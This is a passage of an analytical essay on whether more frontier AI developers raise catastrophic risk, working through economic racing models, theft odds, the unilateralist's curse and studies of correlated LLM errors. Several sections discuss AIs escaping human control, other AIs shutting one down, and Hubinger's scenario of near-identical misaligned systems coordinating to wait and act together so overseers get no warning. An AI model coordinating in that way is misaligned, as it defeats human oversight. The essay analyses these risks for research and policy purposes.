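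The critic estimated a 75% chance that sharing an alignment method would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, compared with 30% for sharing experimental evidence and 20% for sharing safety practices. But a company that shared its method would also give valuable secrets to competitors. The evidence would help mainly by persuading a government to restrain the other companies, which the critic regards as a form of centralisation. Davidson uses "centralisation" more narrowly, to mean that only one project does the large-scale initial training. By that definition, the industry is still decentralised if a regulator must approve each company's training runs, and much of the disagreement about regulation disappears.

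Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a 40% chance of having solved it. If one aligned system is enough to protect everyone, the five projects are certain to succeed. But if one misaligned system is enough to destroy everyone, they are certain to fail, because three of them haven't solved alignment, while the single project still has a 40% chance of success.

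The truth may lie between these extremes. Suppose that each project has a probability *a* of producing an aligned system, and that an aligned system has a probability *s* of containing a misaligned one. A world with one project ends well with probability *a*. A world with two independent projects ends well if both systems are aligned, or if only one is and it contains the other, so the probability is

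*a*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*)*s*

Subtracting *a* shows how much the second project changes the odds:

*a*(1 − *a*)(2*s* − 1)

This is positive if *s* is above one half and negative if it is below. With *a* at 0.4, adding a second project raises the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 50% if *s* is 0.7, and lowers it to 30% if *s* is 0.3. The difficulty of alignment affects the size of the change but not its direction. In this simple model, people who disagree about whether to add a second project must disagree about whether an aligned system would usually win, which is the critic's premise about attack and defence.

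Davidson thought that one good developer would prevail over bad ones at the AI capabilities of the time and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once superhuman systems could design weapons able to end the world. In a later exchange, Davidson was more worried about racing. Having two projects still seemed better than having one, but also better than having six.

### When more AIs can restrain a bad one

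With more than two systems, how well they work together also matters. The essay *“Redundant” AI alignment* models a group of AIs that differ in capability. Each has some chance of going out of control, and the others can shut it down if their combined strength exceeds its own.

The most capable AI is the only one that can escape if the others cannot combine their strength at all. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance that this AI goes wrong, and adding AIs doesn't change it unless more capable AIs are more likely to go wrong. In that case, adding AIs increases the risk, because the most capable AI in a large group tends to be more capable than the most capable in a small one. If the AIs cooperate perfectly, adding more almost always reduces the risk.

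For cases in between, the essay divides the total capability of *M* cooperating AIs by *M*ᵏ, where *k* measures how much they lose by coordinating. It then multiplies the result by a number that is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. Suppose that all the AIs are equally capable, *k* is 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.37, a typical value under the essay's assumptions. Four AIs then have 74% of the strength they need to stop a fifth, and it takes eight to stop one. There may not be that many frontier developers with equally capable systems.

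The essay runs the model with many guesses about these quantities, including an average 5% chance that any one AI goes wrong. When the AIs had fairly similar capabilities, the chance of catastrophe was at most 15% with 95% confidence in a group of ten, and at most about 1% in a group of 200. After a long period of compounding improvement, when a few AIs were far more capable than the others, the chance was still quite likely to exceed 10%, even with 200 AIs.

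These results depend heavily on the guesses, and the model leaves out the possibility that misaligned AIs would help one another escape. But it shows why the number of systems is a poor measure of safety, since fifty weak AIs might be unable to stop a strong one that three strong AIs could have stopped.

### Three chances of theft

A careful developer can still cause harm if someone steals its model. In the critic's example, which uses made-up numbers, a thief who attacks one central project has a 50% chance of success. Three separate projects might each attract less effort, lowering the chance for each to 33%, but the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. The three together would be safer than the central project only if each held the thief's chance below about 21%.

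The example treats the thefts as independent. If there is a 50% chance that all three projects share the same fate, for instance because they rely on the same security software, the chance of at least one theft falls to about 51%, almost the same as for the central project.

The critic also assumes that the three projects have equally capable models. If one is well ahead, a theft from either of the others does less harm, but its rivals are also less able to keep its power in check. Projects that are closer in capability balance one another better, but they also give a thief more places to steal a top model.

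Companies also differ in how much they spend on security, and a thief can look for the one that spends least. Another reader concluded that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Forethought replied that the projects need only be secure enough, even if a single project would be more secure. It expected the US government to be able to protect between two and five projects to the fourth level of a five-level security scale, and perhaps to the fifth, which is meant to keep out the most capable states. A central project might also give thieves more people to bribe or deceive. If three companies with 100 employees each became a national project with 1,000, the number of employees who could leak secrets would more than triple.

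### The unilateralist's curse

Adding developers can also raise the risk, because it becomes more likely that one of them will misjudge a dangerous step. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone and any member can act alone. In such a group, the most optimistic member decides what happens. For example, many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One of them, Thomas Austin, thought a few rabbits could do little harm, and the rabbits’ descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

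Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

Suppose several developers are each deciding whether to publish the weights of a powerful model, and publishing would do harm, with a true value of −1. Each developer estimates this value with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. None of them is selfish or biased, and their estimates are correct on average, but one developer would still publish by mistake 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

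Unlike the risk in the urn, the curse comes from differences in the developers' estimates. If all five always made the same estimate, five would be no more likely to publish than one. In the urn, each new system would add to the danger even if all five agreed, correctly, that it carried a 5% risk.

The remedies differ too. If the five developers vote on publication and follow the majority, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 58% to 3%. If they cannot talk to each other, each can instead require a higher estimate of the benefit before publishing, and that threshold should rise with the number of developers. But if a majority votes to build powerful AI and all five do so, each developer still adds its own chance of catastrophe.

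Bostrom and colleagues also recommend deferring to laws and institutions, and point to the biologists who paused experiments on combining DNA in 1974 until they could agree on guidelines. One objection is that ignoring the majority has often turned out well. Most people with access to the secret documents on the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked would probably have voted against releasing them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle in the past might not have improved matters. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars were once so deferential that they benefited from being pushed to act alone. Neither reply shows how strong the curse is among AI developers today, who have financial reasons to go ahead as well as honest disagreements.

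### When caution varies

The unilateralist's curse concerns differences in judgement about a single act. Lasting differences in caution can also raise the risk, if a reckless developer can do more harm than a careful one can undo. This seems plausible for AI, because one company can speed up the whole industry by releasing a stronger model, but no company can pause it by stopping its own work.

Suppose a careful developer's research and example lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, a reckless developer raises it by three, and a moderately cautious one leaves it unchanged. Four moderately cautious developers would have no effect, but two careful and two reckless ones would raise the chance by four points, even though they are no less cautious on average. If a careful developer instead lowered the chance by three points and a reckless one raised it by one, the same mix of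 developers would lower it by four.

People who already expect AI development to end in disaster have a reason to want variety, because an unusual developer may change the outcome. Evolutionary rescue also depends on variation, but it would rarely work if the worst-suited member of a population could kill all the others.

This argument also applies to who controls each company. A board whose members disagree will tend to avoid extreme decisions, so companies run by such boards are likely to differ less from one another than companies that each answer to one person. If recklessness does the greater harm, five companies run by boards would be safer than five run by individuals.

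### How much the next developer adds

A developer might defend its work by saying that someone else would build the same thing anyway. Suppose that each developer independently has an 80% chance of reaching the point where its AI could kill everyone, and a 10% chance of having aligned the system by then. Suppose also that the first system to reach this point settles the matter, because an aligned one would stop any dangerous system that came later. With *n* developers, the chance of catastrophe is

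0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

This gives 72% for one developer, 86.4% for two and 89.3% for three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, and adding more developers could never bring the total above 90%.

The table compares this case with one where alignment succeeds 95% of the time, and with the critic's assumption that any misaligned system is fatal, even if an aligned one came first. The last column shows how much of the total risk with three developers comes from adding the third.

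| Assumptions | One developer | Two | Three | Third's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system decides, 10% aligned | 72% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 3% |
| First system decides, 95% aligned | 4% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 3% |
| Any misaligned system is fatal, 10% aligned | 72% | 92.2% | 97.8% | 6% |
| Any misaligned system is fatal, 95% aligned | 4% | 7.8% | 11.5% | 32% |

When the first system determines the outcome, better alignment greatly lowers the total risk but leaves the third developer's share of it at 3%. That share is small because another developer would almost certainly have reached the dangerous point anyway. If each developer had only a 10% chance of reaching it, the third developer's share would be 30%.

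If any misaligned system is fatal, the risk added by each later project depends on how dangerous the projects are. If they are very dangerous, the first is probably fatal and later ones add little risk. If they are fairly safe, the third adds 3.7 percentage points, almost as much as the first. The urn is therefore a stronger argument for limiting the number of developers if each one is fairly safe. Someone who expects nearly every project to fail has more reason to oppose building such systems at all than to worry about whether two or three companies build them.

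Each new developer adds less risk when the projects are similar. In the last row, if there is a 50% chance that all the projects succeed or fail together, the total risk for three developers falls from 11.5% to 7.8%, and the third developer adds 1.8 percentage points instead of 3.7.

The developers are responsible for the risk as a group, even if each adds little to it. In the first row, a company that quits alone lowers the risk by only 2.9 points, so each can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would hardly matter, but if all three quit, the risk falls by 89.3 points. None of them should want to continue alone, since that would mean a 72% chance of catastrophe. An agreement to stop would therefore mainly require each company to trust the others to keep it.

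The more companies there are, the harder it is to trust that all of them will keep an agreement. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member of a group can spoil a joint effort. If each company independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, there is a 73% chance that three companies will all keep it, but only a 35% chance that ten will.

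## Whether competition makes AI developers less careful

Even if every developer is equally careful, each one adds a chance of disaster. Competition might also make all of them less careful, in which case a new developer would add its own risk and raise everyone else's. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 23%. If rivalry raises each developer's chance to 10%, the total rises to 41%.

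Most work on this question is theoretical. Economists specify what each company wants and can do, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company can gain by changing only its own. These models show which conditions would push companies towards carelessness, but not how real companies behave.

### Cutting corners to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it dislikes a rival's success as much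 as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If all of them choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. The lower safety also makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance at

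*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety because a team in a crowded race will probably lose, in which case its own recklessness does no harm. The gain from cutting a corner does not shrink in the same way. A large *µ* makes teams more careful, because when teams differ widely in skill, a little less caution seldom changes who wins.

With *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, teams take full precautions when there are two of them, accept a 33% risk of disaster when there are three, and accept a 60% risk when there are five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk with five teams to 20%. Only the winner's AI matters in this model, so extra teams do not add draws from Bostrom's urn, and the whole increase in risk comes from reduced care.

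The risk also depends on what the teams know. The table uses the same values, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If all teams' capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but when a rival is close behind, it can win only by taking few safety precautions.

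Adding a team can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If skill matters much less, with *µ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

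### Racing at a loss

Adding a team to that race also adds the team's capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and divide them among more firms. In their model, each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. Having more firms shifts resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

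Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explained that a firm races because the others are racing anyway and a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it had taken part.

A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, but has a 40% chance of instead causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 30. Even a firm that was certain to win would lose 6 on average. But if two rivals will build AGI regardless, a third firm that stays out loses 12 on average. If it joins and has a one in three chance of winning, it loses only 10.

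The firm would still join the race if the catastrophe were bigger. If the cost rises from 30 to 300, the firm loses 120 by staying out and 118 by joining. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect, because the shared loss appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. Tan concludes that neither more severe risks nor smaller disasters that serve as warnings will deter developers from racing.

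The cancellation holds only if the firm's choice doesn't change the risk. Suppose that joining raises the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 45%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 30, the firm still does slightly better by joining. If the loss is 300, the firm's expected loss is 133 if it joins and 120 if it stays out, so it stays out. The prospect of shared ruin can therefore deter a developer that believes its own restraint would make ruin less likely, but not one that thinks its rivals will create the same danger anyway.

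In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving firms more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When there are few, UChicago Harris reports, extra resources may make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work as well as capability work. Above a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. Limiting every company's computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few competitors.

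### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much faster AI developers would go when competing than under a common rule. The calculation covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. A catastrophe caused by any developer ruins them all.

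Developing AI more slowly lets researchers learn more about safety before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to already dangerous systems for longer. Gan combines these effects in *V*, the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, *H*. *H* is a running total of danger, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%.

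In Gan's main scenario, *V* is larger when developers are going faster. A developer that is going very fast would therefore gain by slowing down, until *V* falls to the smallest reduction in hazard for which it would accept another month's delay. Gan calls this minimum the hurdle, and for a racing developer it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

- *N* is the number of developers.
- *r* is the rate at which a developer discounts later income, 0.25% a month.
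- *κ* measures how much finishing early helps a developer win the market. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5.
- *π* is the share of the industry's future value that goes to the winner as a prize, instead of to every developer that survives. It is 0.5 when there are three developers.

The formula comes from weighing one developer's gain from finishing sooner against the added hazard. If one of *N* equal developers finishes a month sooner, it gains *r* because its income arrives earlier and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* because it is more likely to win the prize. The industry's cumulative hazard rises by only *V*/*N*, because the other developers have not sped up. The developer stops accelerating when *V*/*N* equals its total gain, and multiplying both sides by *N* gives the hurdle.

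For three developers, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a rule set the same speed for all of them, the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25% a month, because one of them would win the prize whatever the speed. Racing developers therefore turn down many delays that would benefit them as a group.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
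|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers describe a scenario, not estimates of the real risk. The 75% is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose *κ* so that three racing developers would go at exactly that speed. The other rows follow from this choice and from further assumptions, such as how quickly safety research reduces risk. If Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Below about 12%, or with a takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of *κ* makes the three developers choose the assumed speed.

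Comparing the rows is more informative than reading any single row, but the comparison also depends on the prize. If *π* is 0.25 instead of 0.5 and *κ* stays the same, three developers produce a 49% risk, which is lower than the risk from two developers competing for the original prize. The common rule in the last row also comes close to halting capability research, leaving it almost no computing power for nearly six years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the lowest risk it could achieve would be 47%.

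Gan assumes that when all developers work at the same speed, the total hazard doesn't depend on how many there are. The rise from 53% to 81% therefore comes only from faster work, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When Gan instead gives each developer a fixed hazard of its own, adding developers sometimes makes each one slow down, but the total risk still rises with each added developer, up to five.

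Caution by one company reduces the risk much less than a rule for all. If one of the three developers slows to the speed that a common rule would set, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. More safety research also helps less than expected, because the developers respond by racing harder. If all three devote 25% of their computing power to it, the risk is still 54%, compared with 4% if they also kept to a common speed. Gan therefore expects the race to continue under the White House accord of September 2026, which calls for audits but sets no speed limit.

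### Sharing the work

In Gan's model, the race would end without any rule on speed if every developer immediately published all its findings about capability, because they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion. Each developer would therefore weigh the whole danger against the whole benefit of speed, and the hurdle would fall to *r*, as under the common rule.

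Real publication would fall short of this. A company that published its findings six months late would have a six-month head start, so part of the race would return. It could also keep some research private. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out of the model, could read what it published. The model also treats catastrophe as the result of misaligned systems, so it does not count the harm that people might do by misusing published findings.

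This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. Those teams learn only how strong their rivals are and cannot use their rivals' work. A company that learns a competitor is close behind has a reason to hurry, but if the two share all their discoveries, neither has a lead to protect by hurrying.

### Similar systems and early release

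Developers can also be careless by releasing a product before testing it properly. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release an AI product now, or test it first and release it later. If one firm releases first, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

Suppose that a safe product earns 100 in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs its maker 280, and each product has a 30% chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases its product untested loses 14 on average in the first period. If tests are perfect, waiting would avoid that loss. But suppose the first firm to release keeps three-quarters of the later market instead of half. Going early then gains 25 whenever both products turn out to be safe. (When only one is safe, its maker gets the whole market anyway.)

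If the two products' faults are independent, both are safe 49% of the time, so releasing early gains a firm about 12 on average. This is less than 14, so neither firm wants to release first. If the products are so alike that they are either both safe or both unsafe, both are safe 70% of the time. The gain is then 17.5, and each firm releases early whatever the other does. The firms would earn more in total if both waited, so Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom.

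Even the firms with different products may end up racing. A firm that expects the other to release early does better by releasing early too, because it then shares the market and bears only half of the first period's loss, which is 7. Both firms waiting and both releasing early are equilibria, and fear of missing out can push them into the second, which is worse.

In the common-fate model, similarity changed only how failures were grouped. Here it can also make developers release products without testing they would otherwise have done. Reducing the advantage of releasing first would weaken this effect.

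Similarity between products can also have the opposite effect when tests are poor. If two firms' products are nearly the same, each firm can learn about its own product from the other's release, so each may wait for the other to go first. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw a harmful product after one period, so it fits faulty medical advice or a wave of fraud better than a system that escapes human control.

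### When two companies slow down unaided

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share and keeps to it, so developers cannot respond when a rival slows down or speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily but more slowly than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race at top speed, or "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

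The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the profits from speed. Suppose that a firm working at top speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10% a year. Suppose also that safety knowledge advances at half the top speed, and that the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms then behave as follows.

| Risk of disaster per year while AI is ahead of safety | What the firms do |
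|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race |
| 5% to 10% | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Pace |

The lower limit is 5% because racing instead of pacing adds five percentage points a year to both firms' profit growth. Below that limit, the firms would choose to race even if they decided together, so better coordination would not help. A constant 4% annual risk gives a 33% chance of disaster over ten years, which the public would be unlikely to accept. The firms in the model accept it because they weigh only their own lost profits, not the harm to anyone else.

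Between the limits, both firms would be better off if both slowed down. However, a firm that slows down against a rival determined to race gives up its lead in return for a short period of safety. Above 10%, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Contrary to Tan's conclusion, greater danger makes these firms more cautious, because a leader that slows down reduces its own risk.

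Pacing also requires each firm to see what the other is doing. If firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them, one that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Knowing about a rival's progress makes these firms safer because they can react to it, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once. Even with full openness, the firms may not slow down if AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge, since they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. The model has only two firms, so it does not show how many could sustain pacing.

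### A race in the laboratory

Real people may not behave like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a racing game online. Each person ran a company competing against one other company. Each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

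The player who had gone further won 100 units of game money, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development. For a player who always chose it, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would play more safely in the 90% version than in the 60% version, but they found no significant difference. They also predicted that people who disliked risk in a separate test would play more safely, and found no support for that either.

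The rules of the game may partly explain the first result. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, that move has only a 10% chance of causing a setback. A player who makes it earns 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing safe throughout and sharing the prize. Players therefore had a strong reason to be slightly unsafe in every version.

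The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their opponents. When a player had just played safe and the two players were level, an unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player's next move would be unsafe.

The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of a player's lead lowered that player's odds of making an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result barely met the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) and did not meet it when the analysis left out each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). Players who had just made an unsafe move did not become safer when they were ahead.

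The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a competitor. To test that, researchers would need to have some people play alone, or vary the prize or the number of rivals. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the risk of an AI catastrophe would fall on everyone.

### Competing to be safe

If customers prefer safer products, competition could make companies more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays for the mistake. The developer and the agencies can both spend money training the model to make fewer such mistakes.

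The competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although for the industry they have only moved from one agency to another. In Gan's model, the same motive to take business from rivals makes developers go too fast.

However, more competitors do not necessarily mean more safety. Suppose that the agencies' services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), that doubling the amount of safety training halves the extra accidents caused by too little training, and that the agencies do the final part of this training themselves. Tsoy's formulas imply that five agencies would each reach a level of safety training 53% above the level that would maximise their joint profit, but 17% below the level reached with only two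 agencies. Each of the five sells less, so each saves less money by preventing accidents. With many agencies, the total amount of safety training can rise again because the developer has more customers to pay for its own safety work.

The developer may spend too little on safety, because it has to bargain over its fees and does not receive the full value of its safety work. It has no competitors in the main model, so Tsoy's result is about the businesses that buy AI rather than the frontier developers that make it. The result covers only everyday errors, such as offensive remarks and bad advice, not catastrophes.

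There is little evidence about the developers themselves. Tan points to several safety researchers who said, when they left leading AI companies in 2024, that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety. They were in a good position to know, but we can't tell from their accounts how much of the hurry came from competition, because even a company without rivals earns money sooner if it releases sooner.

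In September 2026, the heads of leading developers called for a slowdown, as one would expect if competition were forcing them to go faster than they would like. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms in this position have a reason to want rules that bind their rivals too. But critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established companies, which would also give those companies a reason to support it.

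Some developers may already be competing on safety, for instance by publishing frontier safety frameworks to look as responsible as their rivals. But a company gives up far less by publishing a framework than by delaying a release, so publishing one is weak evidence that it would accept a delay. Better evidence would come from comparing how long the same developer tests its models when a rival has just overtaken it and when it has a comfortable lead.

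Customers have less reason to pay for protection against catastrophe than against everyday errors. A travel agency that buys a more reliable chatbot gets most of the benefit itself. If it pays extra for a model that is less likely to escape human control, almost all of the benefit goes to other people, including its competitors. Competition for customers could still reduce the risk of catastrophe if the methods that make a chatbot reliable also make more capable systems easier to control.

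## How alike current AI systems are, and when likeness does harm

The effect of adding an AI developer, good or bad, depends on how similar its systems are to existing ones. If all the systems would succeed or fail together, the number of developers makes little difference. Since 2025, researchers have used several methods to measure how similar AI models are, and the researchers disagree about the degree of similarity.

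### A prediction from 2020

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger predicted that advanced AI systems would be about equally well aligned, so either nearly all of them would be aligned or nearly all would be misaligned.

Hubinger's reasons were mostly economic. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so a developer that can train one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to pay for access than to train their own. The few that compete, such as governments that don't want to depend on a foreign system, will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use their first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which will tend to inherit the earlier systems' alignment. More reckless organisations will eventually be able to build such systems too, but Hubinger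 expected the leading systems to be so far ahead by then that the newcomers would pose little danger.

AI systems may also become more alike as they get larger. When researchers train the same kind of neural network several times, the resulting networks make somewhat different predictions. In some experiments, these differences shrank as the networks grew beyond a certain size.

If Hubinger is right, it matters much less whether there are one or two projects. In the earlier model, a second independent project changes the chance of a good outcome by *a*(1 − *a*)(2*s* − 1), where *a* is each project's chance of producing an aligned system and *s* is the chance that an aligned system contains a misaligned one. If the two projects share one fate with probability *c*, the change shrinks to

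(1 − *c*)*a*(1 − *a*)(2*s* − 1)

With *a* at 0.4, *s* at 0.7 and *c* at 0.9, the second project adds only one percentage point instead of about ten.

Hubinger also drew more worrying conclusions. Nearly identical misaligned systems could coordinate easily, so they might all wait until they could act together successfully. People would then get no warning from one system acting too early. The alignment of the first advanced system would be critical, because it would largely determine the alignment of the rest.

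One reader objected that Hubinger had inferred likeness in alignment from likeness in algorithms without good reason. Developers may use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models (train them further) on different data for different tasks. The reader thought alignment would depend heavily on this stage, and recommended always specifying in what way systems are alike. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point, because once a system is general enough to do every task, further training mostly changes which task it does rather than its underlying aims.

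The reader also expected most systems to be similarly aligned, but thought this would happen because people would work to make all of them safe. The reader still expected warnings, because some misaligned systems would be too incompetent to hide what they were doing.

### The same wrong answers

Two models that are usually right will usually agree, so their agreement is little evidence of how alike they are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks at questions that both models got wrong. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one hosted by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

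| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, and so did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Anyone who measured diversity by counting developers would count those as two separate models.

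Shared origins explain part of the pattern. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture (basic design). But accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the researchers' figures imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, rising to 74% for two models one standard deviation above average.

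Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 jobs. Compared with human ratings, the models tended to be too generous or too harsh about the same candidates. These judgements are subjective, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the human raters.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

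*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model gives each option a probability. Observed agreement is how often two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would do so.

Suppose two models each give the correct option a probability of 70% on average, and every question has four options. By chance, both would pick the correct option 49% of the time and the same wrong one 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 3%, of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. If the models agree 76% of the time, *κ* is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

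Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models had higher values of *κ*. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The researchers' preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to increase diversity. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show whether the trend has continued among today's frontier models.

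Shared errors are a problem when AI systems check each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. Gradient Institute (2026), a research organisation, warns that a group of AI agents with a common weakness may agree on a wrong answer, and that people will take the agreement as a sign of reliability.

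When models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than it appears. If the two models that are each right 70% of the time are independent, they give the same right answer to 49% of questions and the same wrong answer to 3%, so only 6% of their agreed answers are wrong. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those (the average on Helm). They then share a right answer on 55% of questions and a wrong one on 9%, so 14% of their agreed answers are wrong.

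### Rivers and weavers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests with many good answers, which leave more room for variety than multiple-choice questions do. They collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests, picked 100, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. To compare the answers, they turned each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with nearly the same meaning have a similarity score close to 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

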